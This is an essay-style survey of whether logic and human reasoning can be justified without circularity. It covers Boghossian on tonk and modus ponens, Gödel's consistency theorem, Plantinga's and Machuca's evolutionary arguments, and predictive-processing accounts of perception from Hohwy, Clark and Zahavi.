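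A tonk user can defend the rules too. In an example that Boghossian credits to Crispin Wright, she explains that "P tonk Q" is true if and only if "P" is true tonk "Q" is true. This sounds harmless, since the corresponding explanation of "and" is correct. Now suppose that "P" is true. By her first rule, "P" is true tonk "Q" is true, so "P tonk Q" is true. She concludes that her first rule never leads from truth to falsehood.

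### Dummett: explaining without persuading

The philosopher Michael Dummett thought the circularity was harmful only if the argument was meant for someone who seriously doubted the rule. A philosopher who asks why we are entitled to use modus ponens usually doesn't seriously doubt it. She wants an explanation, and she can accept one that uses the rule. Similarly, a doctor can explain out loud how hearing works, even though the patient has to use hearing to follow the explanation.

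According to *To Explain Deduction* (2017), the deepest part of Dummett's project is to explain how deduction can be both legitimate and useful. The two seem to conflict. A deduction is legitimate because its premises already guarantee the conclusion, but then it is unclear how anyone learns something new from it. *The Justification of Deduction* (2001) argues that Dummett's own theory of meaning fails to reconcile legitimacy with usefulness.

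Haack rejected the distinction between persuading and explaining. She argued that deduction isn't justified just because everybody believes it is, since any belief that everybody held would then be justified. People still need a reason to believe that deduction is justified, and an explanation that assumes the rule doesn't supply one. Boghossian objects that he doesn't understand what it would mean to explain why a law of logic is true, unless people had made it true by convention, a theory he considers hopeless.

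Dummett seems right that an argument can be useful without persuading every possible opponent. A student who already uses modus ponens can learn from its proof how the rule is connected with the meaning of "if". But a tonk user would find her own explanation of tonk just as satisfying. Dummett's distinction helps us see what a circular argument might be for, but we still need a way to tell good explanations from bad ones.

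### Boghossian: rules that give words their meaning

Boghossian thinks that logical words get their meaning from the inferences people make with them. Someone who was never willing to infer "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q" (modus ponens) would not mean *if* by "if", so she would lack the concept she needed to ask whether modus ponens is valid. Boghossian concludes that people are entitled to use such a "meaning-constituting" rule without first justifying it, and that they may then use it in an argument for its own validity.

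Other rules don't get this privilege. One is the rule that any statement implies that all snow is white. Its users could easily use it to prove that it is valid, but it isn't part of what "all", "snow" or "white" means. Tonk fails for a different reason. When A is true and B is false, its first rule requires "A tonk B" to be true, because it follows from A, and its second rule requires it to be false, because B follows from it. No truth table can satisfy both rules, so Boghossian holds that "tonk" has no meaning for them to constitute.

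If someone consistently used modus morons, inferring "P" from "Q" and "if P then Q", and never inferred "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q", we might decide that by "if P then Q" she meant what we mean by "if Q then P". Her rule would then be valid, because it would be modus ponens in different words. This supports Boghossian's idea that the meaning of a word and the rules for using it can't be completely separated.

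But it isn't clear that understanding "if" requires accepting modus ponens. In 1985 the philosopher Vann McGee proposed a counterexample. Before the American presidential election of 1980, the Republican Ronald Reagan was well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter in the polls, and another Republican, John Anderson, was a distant third. McGee considered this argument:

1. If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
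2. A Republican will win.
3. So if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.

People who had seen the polls had good reason to believe both premises, but not the conclusion, since Carter was much more likely than Anderson to win if Reagan lost. Many philosophers deny that this example refutes modus ponens, and it doesn't affect "if" as the truth table defines it. But McGee was plainly a competent English speaker who understood "if". *On the Status and Sources of the A Priori* (2023) notes that Boghossian's account has changed considerably and that Timothy Williamson still argues against it.

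Boghossian admits that he has no full account of what makes a rule meaning-constituting. A deeper problem is that to show that tonk fails his test, we have to reason about its truth table using ordinary logic. A tonk user can prove anything, including that tonk passes. The restriction may well pick out the right rules, but only people who already reason well can apply it correctly.

Boghossian accepts that our reasons for trusting logic could never persuade a determined skeptic. He thinks they are still genuine reasons, because a person can have a genuine reason for a belief without being able to persuade such a skeptic. The alternative is that nobody has any reason to trust logic. But people could reach that conclusion only by reasoning, so they would have no reason to accept it either.

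### Gödel and the value of a clean bill of health

In mathematics, a formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference exact enough for a computer to check every proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. In 1931 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published his second incompleteness theorem, which implies that no consistent formal system that includes a reasonable amount of arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

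Gödel found a way to represent statements and proofs by numbers, so that a system of arithmetic could be used to prove things about its own proofs. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. Construct a statement G that amounts to "G has no proof in this system".
2. If the system proved G, it could also prove that G has a proof, which contradicts G. So if the system is consistent, it doesn't prove G.
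3. This reasoning can be carried out inside the system, which therefore proves "if this system is consistent, then G".
4. If the system also proved that it was consistent, it would prove G, by modus ponens.
5. But by step 2, a consistent system doesn't prove G. So a consistent system doesn't prove its own consistency.

A system's proof of its own consistency would reassure nobody, because in ordinary logic an inconsistent system proves everything, even without tonk. Suppose it proves both that snow is white and that snow is not white. From the first, it follows that either snow is white or the moon is made of cheese. Since snow is not white, the moon is made of cheese. The system could prove its own consistency in the same way.

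The formula for the value of a check gives the same answer. An inconsistent system is certain to contain a proof of its own consistency, so such a proof can't be more likely to exist if the system is consistent, and its existence can't raise anyone's confidence that it is. In a system covered by Gödel's theorem, such a proof would show that the system is inconsistent. The logician Dan Willard constructed some weaker systems of arithmetic that are consistent and prove their own consistency, but their proofs are no better as evidence.

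Mathematicians can prove a system consistent by using principles from outside it. Gerhard Gentzen did this for standard arithmetic in 1936, but he needed a principle that standard arithmetic cannot prove, and someone who doubted arithmetic might doubt that principle too. Another reason for confidence is that mathematicians have used arithmetic for a very long time without finding a contradiction. They might have found one, as Bertrand Russell did in the system of the German logician Gottlob Frege. Russell wrote to Frege in 1902 with a contradiction he had derived from Frege's axioms, and Frege had to accept that his system had failed.

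Gödel's theorem is about formal systems, and it doesn't show that human reasoning is unreliable or that the brain can't be understood. But the simpler point about inconsistency does apply to people. If their way of reasoning is bad enough to prove anything, they can also use it to prove that it is reliable.

### A problem for every science

Quine hoped that experience could justify logic, as it does the rest of science. On his view, scientists combine a theory with a logic, see what the combination predicts, and may revise either one if the predictions fail. The best logic is the one in the combination that does best overall. Boghossian replies that scientists would need logic to choose the best combination. They would have to reason, for example, that the best combination is the one that makes certain predictions, that this one makes them, and that it is therefore the best. Experience might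 help settle a dispute about one law of logic while the others stayed in place, but it couldn't support all the basic laws at once.

Physics, psychology and logic itself can't justify modus ponens without using it either, so it would be unfair to single out neuroscience for this. But neuroscience still can't be the foundation of logic, and the truth table is a better place to look for one. Suppose researchers recorded the neurons behind modus ponens in ten million inferences and never saw one lead from truths to a falsehood. Dogramaci points out that a record of successes is only inductive evidence, which is too weak to explain how sure we are that the rule is valid. Some mathematical conjectures had enormous support of this kind before someone disproved them. A logician's proof of the rule relies on modus ponens and a few other simple steps. A neuroscientist's proof would also rely on electrodes,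 statistics and a theory of what the neurons were doing, all of which are easier to doubt than modus ponens.

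## Evolutionary arguments for and against trust in our faculties

Logicians can prove that modus ponens is valid without asking how people came to use it. Biologists do ask, and some philosophers hope that the answer will show how far people can trust their senses, memory and reason. But the same biology seems to support opposite conclusions. Machuca compares two arguments about all our faculties at once, which share two premises:

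1. Natural selection shaped our ways of forming beliefs.
2. Natural selection favours only what helps creatures survive and reproduce.

They differ in the third:

- The vindicating argument adds that forming mostly true beliefs is better for survival and reproduction than forming mostly false ones. It concludes that we are justified in believing that our faculties are reliable.
- The debunking argument adds that false beliefs can be just as good for survival and reproduction as true ones. It concludes that we are not justified in believing that our faculties are reliable.

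The debunker claims that we lack good reason to trust our faculties, not that they are unreliable. This conclusion is an undercutting defeater, like the news that a calculator has a faulty chip, which removes our reason to trust its answers without showing that they are wrong.

Taken literally, the two versions of the third premise are compatible. Someone who thinks every snake is venomous has many false beliefs about snakes but is very unlikely to die of snakebite, and true beliefs could still be more useful on the whole. To contradict the vindicator, the debunker needs the stronger premise that our ancestors' survival gives us no good reason to expect our beliefs to be mostly true.

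Both arguments rely on the faculties whose reliability is in question. This makes the vindicating argument epistemically circular. The debunking argument instead defeats itself, because if its conclusion is right, nobody is justified in believing its premises. Machuca borrows a distinction from Richard Fumerton, who calls an argument formally self-refuting if its conclusion contradicts its premises, and epistemically self-refuting if its conclusion removes our justification for them. The debunking argument is only epistemically self-refuting, because evolution could have produced us exactly as biologists describe even if we weren't justified in believing it.

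### Plantinga's probability

The best-known debunking argument comes from the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga, a Christian who uses it against naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God. In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, he asks for the probability

P(R | N & E),

where R is the claim that our faculties are reliable, N is naturalism, and E is the claim that we evolved as current theory describes. He traces his worry to Charles Darwin, who wrote of a "horrid doubt" about whether anyone could trust the convictions of a mind that had developed from the minds of lower animals.

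To avoid bias in our own favour, Plantinga considers creatures like us on another planet. He argues that the answer depends on whether what they believe affects what they do. Most naturalists think that beliefs are structures in the brain, and the electrical and chemical properties of such a structure seem to be enough to move the muscles. If the content of a belief has no effect on behaviour, natural selection can't weed out false beliefs, and he puts the probability of R at about 0.2. If content does affect behaviour, he is willing to allow 0.9. He gives the first possibility a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.3, so

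P(R | N & E) = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41.

He calls the idea of an exact calculation "laughable", and needs to show only that the probability is below one half or impossible to estimate. But even the rough result depends heavily on the weights. If we swap them, so that content probably does affect behaviour, the probability is 0.69.

The obvious objection is that false beliefs get creatures killed. In *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism* (2000), Plantinga quotes Quine's remark that creatures who reason badly from experience have "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind". Plantinga replies that beliefs and desires produce behaviour together, so a false belief can be harmless if it is paired with the right desire. For example, a prehistoric man named Paul who sees a tiger might want to pet it and believe that the best way to do so is to run away.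 To show that nearly all of a creature's beliefs could be both false and useful, Plantinga imagines a tribe who think everything is a witch. They believe that some witches are good to eat and others are dangerous, so they eat and flee at the right times.

Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, object that natural selection can act only on variants that actually arise. Zebras run from lions instead of shooting them with machine guns because no zebra was ever born with a machine gun, not because running works better. Plantinga would have to show that minds like Paul's existed among our ancestors, and being able to imagine them isn't enough.

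They also find a flaw in the idea that natural selection responds only to behaviour. True belief and survival can be related even if knowing whether a creature's beliefs are true doesn't help us predict its survival once we know how it behaves. Similarly, once we know that a storm is approaching, a barometer doesn't help us predict whether it will rain, but a low reading is still a good sign of rain. True beliefs might regularly accompany useful behaviour in the same way.

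Plantinga has another argument directed at naturalists who think a belief's content is a pattern of activity in the brain. The pattern would cause the same behaviour whether the belief was true or false, so he gives each belief a 50 percent chance of being true. If a creature has 1,000 independent beliefs, the chance that at least three quarters of them are true is less than 1 in 10⁵⁸.

This number depends on treating beliefs like coin tosses, which are independent and equally likely to land either way. But if a pattern of brain activity counts as a belief about tigers partly because tigers normally cause it, then such beliefs will usually be true when they occur. The beliefs also aren't independent, since thousands of them come from the same pair of eyes. Cross, in *On Plantinga on Belief in Naturalism*, expects the debate to continue until philosophers settle several larger questions, including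 whether a scientific theory can explain how beliefs get their content.

### A doubt that removes its own grounds

Plantinga argues that if this probability is low, anyone who realises it and accepts naturalism and evolution has an undercutting defeater for R. He compares this person to someone who buys a thermometer and then learns that the factory's owner deliberately makes some faulty ones. She doesn't know how many are faulty, but she shouldn't trust her thermometer's reading. In another example, a woman believes she has taken XX, a drug that ruins the memory, perception and reasoning of 95 percent of those who take it. The other 5 percent have a gene that protects them. If her doctor seems to telephone to say she has the gene, she can't rely on the call, because she may be hallucinating it.

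A defeater for R is also a defeater for everything else she believes, including naturalism and evolution. Plantinga concludes that nobody who understands the argument can rationally believe both. As Cross emphasises, this conclusion concerns rational belief, not truth, so naturalism could be true and well supported by evidence. Plantinga does not object to evolution itself, which he thinks God could have guided.

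Plantinga imagines the naturalist going for a check-up at a "cognitive-reliability laboratory" at MIT. This would not reassure her, because she would have to trust her faculties to believe that the laboratory exists, that she went there and that the scientists found nothing wrong.

Fitelson and Sober reply that the naturalist may have grounds other than naturalism and evolution for believing that our faculties are reliable. The chance of drawing the seven of diamonds from a full deck is only 1 in 52, but a person who has drawn it can see that she has. Plantinga would answer that nobody has cast doubt on the card player's eyesight, whereas the naturalist now has reason to doubt the faculties that supply all her grounds.

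They have a better objection to the step from doubting R to doubting everything. R is the claim that the great bulk of our beliefs are true. A person could give up the claim that 90 percent of her beliefs are true and still think that most of them are. She should then be less confident in general, but she would have no reason to abandon every belief.

If the doubt does extend to everything, a strange thing happens. In a passage from 1993 that Machuca quotes, Plantinga describes a loop:

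1. The naturalist trusts her faculties and accepts the argument against trusting them.
2. She therefore has reason to doubt all her beliefs.
3. These include the beliefs on which the argument depends, so she loses her reason for doubt.
4. With no reason for doubt, she trusts her faculties again, and the argument regains its force.

He suggests that after a few rounds we might give up and join David Hume in a game of backgammon, one of Hume's remedies for skeptical despair.

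By 2000 Plantinga denied that she returns to where she started. Her only reason to doubt the argument is that her faculties may be unreliable, which is also a reason to keep doubting them. The drug example supports him. If the woman begins to wonder whether XX exists because it may have damaged her memory, she has hardly recovered her grounds for trusting her memory. Her position is still odd, though, because she can no longer rely on any reason she gives for her doubt.

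### Machuca's case for suspending judgement

Machuca argues that the two arguments create a dilemma for anyone who accepts evolution. If they adopt the debunker's third premise, their position defeats itself, and if they adopt the vindicator's, they argue in a vicious circle. They can avoid both problems by accepting neither premise, but then they have no view about whether their faculties are reliable. Since both arguments look unacceptable, Machuca concludes that people who claim to follow the norms of reason should suspend judgement. He raises the possibility that reason itself is at fault, because applying its standards strictly may lead to dead ends.

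Machuca avoids asserting that reason is defective. He follows the Pyrrhonists, the ancient skeptics whose arguments Sextus Empiricus recorded. They tried to set arguments of apparently equal strength against each other, without claiming to prove either side wrong.

Machuca's conclusion depends on rejecting the view that some epistemic circles are benign. Alston defended such a circle partly by arguing that demanding a prior justification for trusting perception leads to an infinite regress. Machuca points out that infinitists think justification consists in an endless chain of reasons, and asks why a circle should be better than a regress. Besides, a demand that leads to a regress might still be correct, in which case we would have to admit that our beliefs are not justified.

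Bergmann argues that accepting some circular arguments is less objectionable than accepting radical skepticism. Machuca replies that we need not believe either of two objectionable views. He suspects that philosophers approve of certain circular arguments only because they are determined to avoid skepticism, and he compares this to waving a magic wand. As an example, he quotes Andrew Moon, who defends some circular arguments but admits he feels uncomfortable using his memory to support its own reliability.

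This may be their motive, but it is a respectable one. Someone who is shown a proof that 1 equals 2 can reject it before finding the mistake, because she is surer that the conclusion is false than that every step is right. Machuca would say that rejecting skepticism this way begs the question. However, he claims to argue only from what non-skeptics already accept, and they accept that they know a great deal. If their standards of justification conflict with that belief, they have to revise one or the other, and they could choose to revise the standards.

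Another reply is that suspending judgement also undermines itself. In *Reasoning one's Way out of Skepticism*, Rinard argues that people who doubt that we know anything about the outside world should also doubt their memories, since a brain created a minute ago with false memories would notice nothing wrong. But people need memory to follow any argument too long to hold in mind all at once, and the argument for suspending judgement is that long. So a person who accepts it believes that she ought to suspend judgement, while having no view about whether arguments of this length can justify a belief. If she gives up that belief too, she has no reason left to resist believing she has hands when she seems to see them. Rinard thinks that rationality can't forbid every possible attitude, so it must require us to believe that skepticism is false.

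Rinard also describes a way out of loops like Plantinga's. A person who has gone through the loop once knows where the skeptic's premises lead. The next time she considers them, she can decline to accept them, even if they seem as plausible as before and she can't say which one is false.

Machuca replies that he doesn't claim his own suspension of judgement is justified. He says it is simply how he reacts to the arguments, perhaps because of his philosophical training or his evolutionary history. This avoids inconsistency, but a report of his reaction gives nobody else a reason to suspend judgement.

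### Whether the two arguments are on a par

A self-defeating argument can still be a problem for the people it is aimed at. Suppose a guidebook's preface contains the sentence "Most of the statements in this book are false." A tourist can't use this sentence to prove the book worthless, because it may itself be false. But she can't consistently believe everything in the book. In the same way, someone who trusts her faculties and accepts the debunker's premises has conflicting beliefs, whether or not the debunker believes any of them. The argument doesn't establish which belief she should give up, and she may decide that the third premise is the weakest.

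She can't keep her confidence just by having no opinion about that premise. In *Why undermining evolutionary debunkers is not enough*, Del Rio (2021) argues, about moral debunking arguments, that it is incoherent to suspend judgement on one premise of a valid argument, accept the others and still deny the conclusion. But someone who wants to keep her confidence can also question whether the argument is valid. Machuca's version needs the further premise that we have no other grounds for trusting our faculties, which Fitelson and Sober reject.

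The vindicating argument can show that a view is coherent. In *Circular and Question-Begging Responses to Religious Disagreement and Debunking Arguments*, Moon calls a claim "self-promoting" if being justified in believing it gives a person reason to think she believes it reliably. The claim that selection favours true beliefs is a good candidate, as is Plantinga's belief in a God who wanted human beings to have knowledge. Being self-promoting can't by itself make these claims evidence against each other. Fitelson and Sober also point out that believers in God are no better able than naturalists to answer a doubt about everything.

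William Talbott suggested that a person who fears she has taken XX could regain trust in her faculties by noticing that her memories and experiences are coherent. In *It's No Illusion!*, Plantinga considers the same situation from the outside. If Sam has taken XX and his experience seems coherent to him, Plantinga still gives him only about a 5 percent chance of being reliable.

That is right if the drug's victims nearly always find their experience coherent, but not otherwise. Suppose everyone with the protective gene finds their experience coherent. If half of the victims do as well, Sam's chance of being reliable rises from 5 to about 10 percent. If only one victim in a hundred does, it rises to 84 percent. So coherence can be excellent evidence for an observer who knows how the drug works. Sam is less able to use it because, as Plantinga notes, he has to rely on his memory to tell whether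 his experience has been coherent.

The timing of the reassurance also matters. In another of Talbott's examples, a man learns that as a child he was exposed to a substance that destroys the mind and was then given the cure. Plantinga agrees that this man need not doubt his faculties, because he learned of the danger and the cure together, but insists that naturalists know of no such cure. If natural selection does favour true beliefs, though, that fact would serve as the cure, and people could learn it along with the rest of evolutionary theory. The vindicating argument could then prevent a general doubt from arising, although it couldn't remove an existing one.

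So one argument may still be stronger than the other, even though both have a defect of form. That depends largely on which third premise is better supported, and the answer may differ from one faculty to another. It is hard to see how animals could find food and avoid cliffs without perceiving them fairly accurately. Abstract theory is less clearly needed for survival. Plantinga jokes that only "the occasional assistant professor of logic" needs to prove Gödel's theorems to survive and reproduce. Fitelson and Sober agree that selection might have left us much worse at theory than at simple perception, but they add that modus ponens may be useful both for avoiding tigers and for quantum physics.

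Evolution is itself a theory, so biologists have to apply this warning to their own work. Fitelson and Sober think it should make them humble and careful, a much weaker conclusion than Plantinga wanted. Biologists can also use the faculties that selection probably made good to check the ones it may have neglected. For example, predicting that a certain kind of fossil will turn up in rocks of a certain age takes a lot of abstract reasoning, but anyone with decent eyesight can help look for it.

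## The theory that the brain predicts its inputs

A person looking for fossils has to work out what is on the ground from the light entering her eyes. The light alone isn't enough, because a small stone nearby and a large one farther away can produce the same image. According to predictive processing, an ambitious theory in neuroscience, the brain deals with this ambiguity by using a model of the things that cause its sensory signals. It predicts the signals from the model and revises the model to reduce the error in its predictions.

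The philosopher Jakob Hohwy, in *The self-evidencing brain*, explores the boldest version of the theory, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's, in which all the brain does is reduce prediction error. The brain works in layers. Each layer predicts the input it receives from the layer below and passes upwards only the part it did not predict. Lower layers predict fast changes, and higher layers predict slower regularities.

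### Correcting one prediction

A blurred signal is weaker evidence than a sharp one, so the same prediction error should lead to a smaller revision when the signal is blurred. According to the theory, the brain therefore weights predictions and signals by their precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, a measure of how widely values are spread around their average.

Suppose that a woman is reaching for a cup. Her brain predicts one distance to the cup, and her eyes signal another. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, then Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, gives

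new estimate = prediction + w × (signal − prediction),

where

w = precision of signal / (precision of signal + precision of prediction).

Suppose the prediction is 40 cm, with a variance of 4 and so a precision of 0.25, and the signal is 50 cm. In a dim room, the signal might have a variance of 16 and so a precision of 0.0625. Then w is 0.2, and the estimate moves only to 42 cm. With a lamp on, the signal's variance might fall to 1, which gives a precision of 1. Then w is 0.8, and the estimate moves to 48 cm.

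The accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the precisions. If her brain wrongly gives its prediction a variance of 0.25 instead of 4, w is 0.2 even with the lamp on, and the estimate stays at 42 cm. If the cup is really 50 cm away, her fingers will close on nothing. This gives her brain a new and very clear error, which may lead to a better estimate.

The brain can also reduce an error by changing the signal. On Hohwy's account, the brain moves an arm by predicting how the arm would feel in its new position, and reflexes then move the arm until the prediction comes true. But before the arm moves, all the signals indicate that it is still, so the brain might be expected to drop the prediction. Hohwy proposes that the brain temporarily gives those signals less weight. Sensations should therefore be duller during a person's own movements, which would explain why people can't easily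 tickle themselves. He and his colleagues found that people couldn't tickle themselves even during an illusion of having swapped bodies with someone else.

### Why the theory looks like a vindication

If the theory is right, human brains approximately follow the rules of probability theory when they make inferences, and did so long before Bayes. Hohwy also thinks the theory avoids an old problem about perception, which is that nobody can compare how a cup looks with the cup as it is apart from all perception. The brain can, however, compare the signals it predicted with those it received, because it has access to both.

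He writes that reducing the difference is guaranteed to approximate the true state of affairs, "modulo malfunction and skepticism". The guarantee therefore holds only if the brain is working properly and the skeptic's scenarios are false. But a person who asks whether her perception is reliable wants to know whether those conditions hold.

The mathematics has the same limitation. Under some simplifying assumptions, the total prediction error equals a quantity called free energy:

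free energy = surprise + divergence.

Surprise is high when the signals are improbable under the model. The divergence is the gap between the brain's current hypothesis and the conclusion that follows from the model and the signals by Bayes' theorem. The divergence is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise. The brain can reduce free energy using only its model and its signals. As the divergence shrinks, the hypothesis approaches the best conclusion the model allows, but that conclusion may still be false if the model is bad. In Yudkowsky's urn example, too, the conclusion depended on the starting assumptions.

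In *Can Contemporary Cognitive Science Coherently Accommodate Itself?*, the philosopher Avner Baz discusses how Andy Clark, one of the theory's leading defenders, also applies it to hallucinations and delusions. Clark accepts that milder cases, in which people make the evidence fit what they already think, occur everywhere in science and ordinary life. If accurate perceptions and delusions both come from brains reducing prediction error, learning that a belief arose in this way doesn't help us decide whether it is true.

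### A footprint in the snow

The theory also looks like a threat, because the brain has only its own signals as evidence. Hohwy develops this worry with an idea from the philosopher of science Carl Hempel, who called an explanation "self-evidencing" if the event it explains is an essential part of the only evidence for it. For example, the expansion of the universe explains why light from certain stars is shifted towards red, and this red shift is a core part of the evidence for that expansion.

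Hohwy adapts an example from Peter Lipton. You look out of the window and see a footprint in the snow, and the best explanation is that a burglar has been there. The burglar explains the footprint, and the footprint is your evidence for the burglar. This circle is harmless because you could see the footprint without already believing in the burglar.

The circle becomes harmful if someone suggests that hoaxers made the footprint to frighten you. You can't dismiss this by appealing to the burglar, since the footprint was your only reason to believe in him. Hohwy presents the hoax as a doubt about whether the evidence occurred, but there is a mark in the snow either way, so the doubt is about what caused it.

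Some invented numbers show how one footprint can be good evidence and yet fail to answer the doubt. Suppose that before you looked out, you gave a burglar a probability of 5 percent, a hoaxer 5 percent, and neither 90 percent. A burglar or a hoaxer would leave a visible footprint 80 percent of the time, and otherwise there is a 2 percent chance of finding one. After you see the footprint, the probability of a burglar is

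(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 41%.

The footprint has made a burglar about eight times as likely as before, but it has done the same for the hoaxer, and each now has a probability of 41 percent. You could never tell the two apart using more footprints of the same kind. You would need independent evidence, such as missing silver.

Hohwy argues that the brain is in the same position with respect to everything outside it. The brain's model gains support by explaining the signals the brain receives. The brain may be able to collect more signals to address a particular doubt, but it has no further evidence to collect about a doubt that covers all its signals at once, because collecting it would require us "to crawl outside of our own brains". Hohwy calls the limit of what the brain can use without inference the evidentiary boundary. Even a person's own muscles and heart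 lie beyond it, in principle as hidden from the brain as distant galaxies. He concludes that the theory entails skepticism, since nobody can rule out that an evil scientist is producing all the signals.

This is a fairly mild skepticism. If an evil scientist would send exactly the signals that an ordinary world sends, then no signal can change the odds between the two hypotheses. Someone who starts out thinking the ordinary world is a million times more likely will go on thinking so, and Bayes' theorem allows that starting point. Hohwy has shown that the signals can't justify it, but skeptics said this before anyone had a theory of prediction error, and he hasn't given a new reason to think that the scientist exists.

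### Clark's reply

In *Busting out*, Clark agrees that brains are prediction machines but rejects the inference that minds are confined to skulls. He argues that a predictive brain can be part of a larger circuit, and that the body and its actions help put people in touch with the world.

One of Clark's earlier examples, which Hohwy discusses, is a baseball outfielder running to make a catch. He keeps adjusting his run so that the ball appears to move in a straight line, which takes him to where it will land without his having to calculate its path. In another example, which Clark devised with David Chalmers, a man with mild Alzheimer's disease uses a notebook to find his way to a museum, much as other people use their memories.

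Hohwy replies that the outfielder's brain is still predicting signals. It predicts that the ball will appear to move in a straight line, and the body moves to correct any departure from that line. In his view, the notebook is just an outside object whose signals the owner has learned to treat as very precise.

They also disagree about whether there is a single boundary. *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, a companion to Clark's reply, uses a concept from statistics. A Markov blanket around part of a system is a set of states such that anyone who knows them learns nothing more about the part by looking farther out. These blankets can be nested. Hohwy accepts this but gives priority to the system that keeps prediction error lowest in the long run, which he thinks is the nervous system. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues are wary of this approach, and list the boundaries of the mind among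 the debates that Markov blankets have "(supposedly)" resolved.

Where the mind ends matters little to the question of reliability. A ruler can show that someone has misjudged a length, whether or not we count the ruler as part of her mind. How useful it is as a check depends on whether it is prone to the same errors as her eyesight.

Clark has a better point about what people perceive. In a 2013 passage that Hohwy quotes, Clark insists that we perceive the world itself and not an internal hypothesis about it. We perceive the cup by means of the brain's inferences, much as a man sees a page through his reading glasses without seeing the glasses and inferring the page. This seems right, but a person can be in direct contact with the world and still get it wrong, as when a man misreads a page through somebody else's glasses. Action doesn't help against the most extreme doubt either. *How to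 Entrain Your Evil Demon* (Hohwy 2017) considers the role of action in the theory and maintains that the skepticism remains. A demon who controlled all of a brain's signals could also supply the right ones after every attempted movement.

### Zahavi: how do we know there is a brain?

Some defenders of predictive processing, including the neuroscientist Chris Frith, say that we perceive the brain's model of the world rather than the world itself. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger says that the pink of a sunset belongs to a model in the brain, and that the evening sky itself is colourless. Zahavi (2018), in *Brain, Mind, World*, objects that if the world of experience is a construction of the brain, the brain that neuroscientists observe must be one too. Surgeons and researchers rely on perception when they look at brains and brain scans, so if we can't trust perception about cups and sunsets,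 we can't trust it about brains. Zahavi therefore thinks that explaining how we could know about the brain is a more serious problem than explaining how we could know about the world outside it.

He puts this as a dilemma:

- If the observed brain is a construction, the theory explains how the brain produces representations by appealing to one of those representations. This looks circular and explains nothing.
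- If the observed brain is real and we see it as it is, the theory has exempted one object from its own doubts. It is unclear what could justify this, or why other objects don't qualify.

The objection goes back at least to the nineteenth century. The physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz, an early defender of the idea that perception is unconscious inference, held that sensations are only signs of their causes and need not resemble them. Friedrich Albert Lange at first welcomed this as scientific support for Immanuel Kant's view that we know things only as they appear to us. But Lange then pointed out that the eye, the optic nerve and the brain are also things that appear to us. The physiology that was supposed to explain how ideas arise was therefore itself a set of ideas, and it cast doubt on its own premises, as the debunking argument from evolution does.

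Zahavi rejects several replies. Like Machuca, he considers it circular to defend our representations by appealing to evolution. He also rejects the reply that scientists check one another's work, because if experience is a simulation, other scientists are as doubtful as anything else outside it. One could also say that science is fallible but still our best bet. Zahavi answers that the question is how people who think experience is a simulation can be so confident that physics describes the world outside it, not whether science is worthwhile.

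Frith answers such worries by saying that a model only has to work, whether or not it describes reality accurately. The same standard would have to apply to predictive processing. The theory would then be useful for predicting the results of experiments, but it would give us no reason to believe that experience is a construction.

### The realist's answer

A realist, who thinks that brains and cups exist whether or not anyone perceives them, can point out that "construction" is ambiguous. A surgeon's brain may construct her experience of a patient's brain without constructing the patient's brain, just as a cartographer constructs a map of a coast without constructing the coast. On this reading, Zahavi's circle is harmless. Scientists use their experiences of brains to learn about brains, and use brains to explain experiences, much as an optician can use his eyes to study how eyes work.

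The realist doesn't have to make the brain an exception either, and can say that cups, hearts and brains are all real and that people know about all of them with the help of inference. Hohwy appears to hold this view, since he remarks that the brain is itself one of the hidden causes the mind has to infer. He can consistently cite brain experiments as long as his skepticism means only that we can't rule out an evil scientist. If it meant that we have no good reason to believe anything about outside causes, he would have no good reason to believe in the experiments.

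Zahavi leaves room for such an answer. He objects to the claim that experience is a simulation, and doesn't decide whether predictive processing requires that claim. In a note he adds that the steps between an object and our experience of it may be what allows us to see the object at all. So his objection succeeds against anyone who argues that experience can't be trusted because the brain constructs it, but not against someone who accepts that the brain constructs experience and draws no such conclusion.

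Baz also objects to Clark's version. Clark holds that people perceive the real world, but divided up according to human needs and actions. He assumes that human beings are fundamentally matter, and that perception starts with energy striking the senses. Baz argues that a complete theory of human thought should also cover the thinking that produced the theory. In that case, Clark's materialism is just another model that has proved useful to a brain. Other brains have arrived at dualism, the view that mind and matter are distinct, and dualists seem to get on equally well.

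This is a fair criticism of anyone who claims that predictive processing proves materialism. But Baz compares how well people do in life, which is a poor test of a scientific theory. A dualist and a materialist can be equally good at finding their keys, and they can run the same experiment on tickling and agree about the result. The experiment needs working equipment and honest records, neither of which depends on materialism.

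Hohwy (2026) extends his account in *The Self-Evidencing Agent*. He proposes that to be a human agent is to seek out sensory evidence for one's model of oneself and the world, and he applies this idea to consciousness, value, wisdom and meaning. This is a plausible description of people, but conspiracy theorists also seek out evidence for their models. Whether the search makes someone's beliefs more reliable depends on whether she would notice evidence against them.

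In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston says only that it looks "as if" the brain is making sense of its inputs, and that the mathematical equivalence behind this phrase allows several interpretations. A marble in a bowl also comes to rest at the lowest point as if it had searched for it. If the brain only behaves as if it makes inferences, the theory does even less to show that our reasoning is reliable.

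### The experiments behind the theory

Researchers who test predictive processing rely on their eyes, their memories and their statistics, and the theory gives them little additional reason to trust these. To find out how well people judge distances, a psychologist has to measure the distances, for instance with a tape measure. In the example of the cup, the tape shows that an estimate of 48 cm is off by 2 cm. Knowing that the brain reached 48 cm by Bayes' theorem wouldn't reveal the mistake. The psychologist also had to accept Bayes' theorem as a norm before she could call the brain's calculation a good one.

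The experiments can still be good evidence for the theory. If people had been able to tickle themselves during the body-swap illusion, that would have counted against Hohwy's account of movement, so the experiment did test the account. The claim that the brain does nothing except reduce prediction error is much harder to test. People play and look for new experiences, which seems likely to produce prediction errors. Baz reports that Clark explains this by appealing to evolution, culture and human flourishing. Baz complains that "prediction error" then ends up meaning something like a prediction that doesn't help a person flourish. A theory that could explain any behaviour in this way would not be supported by the behaviour it explained.

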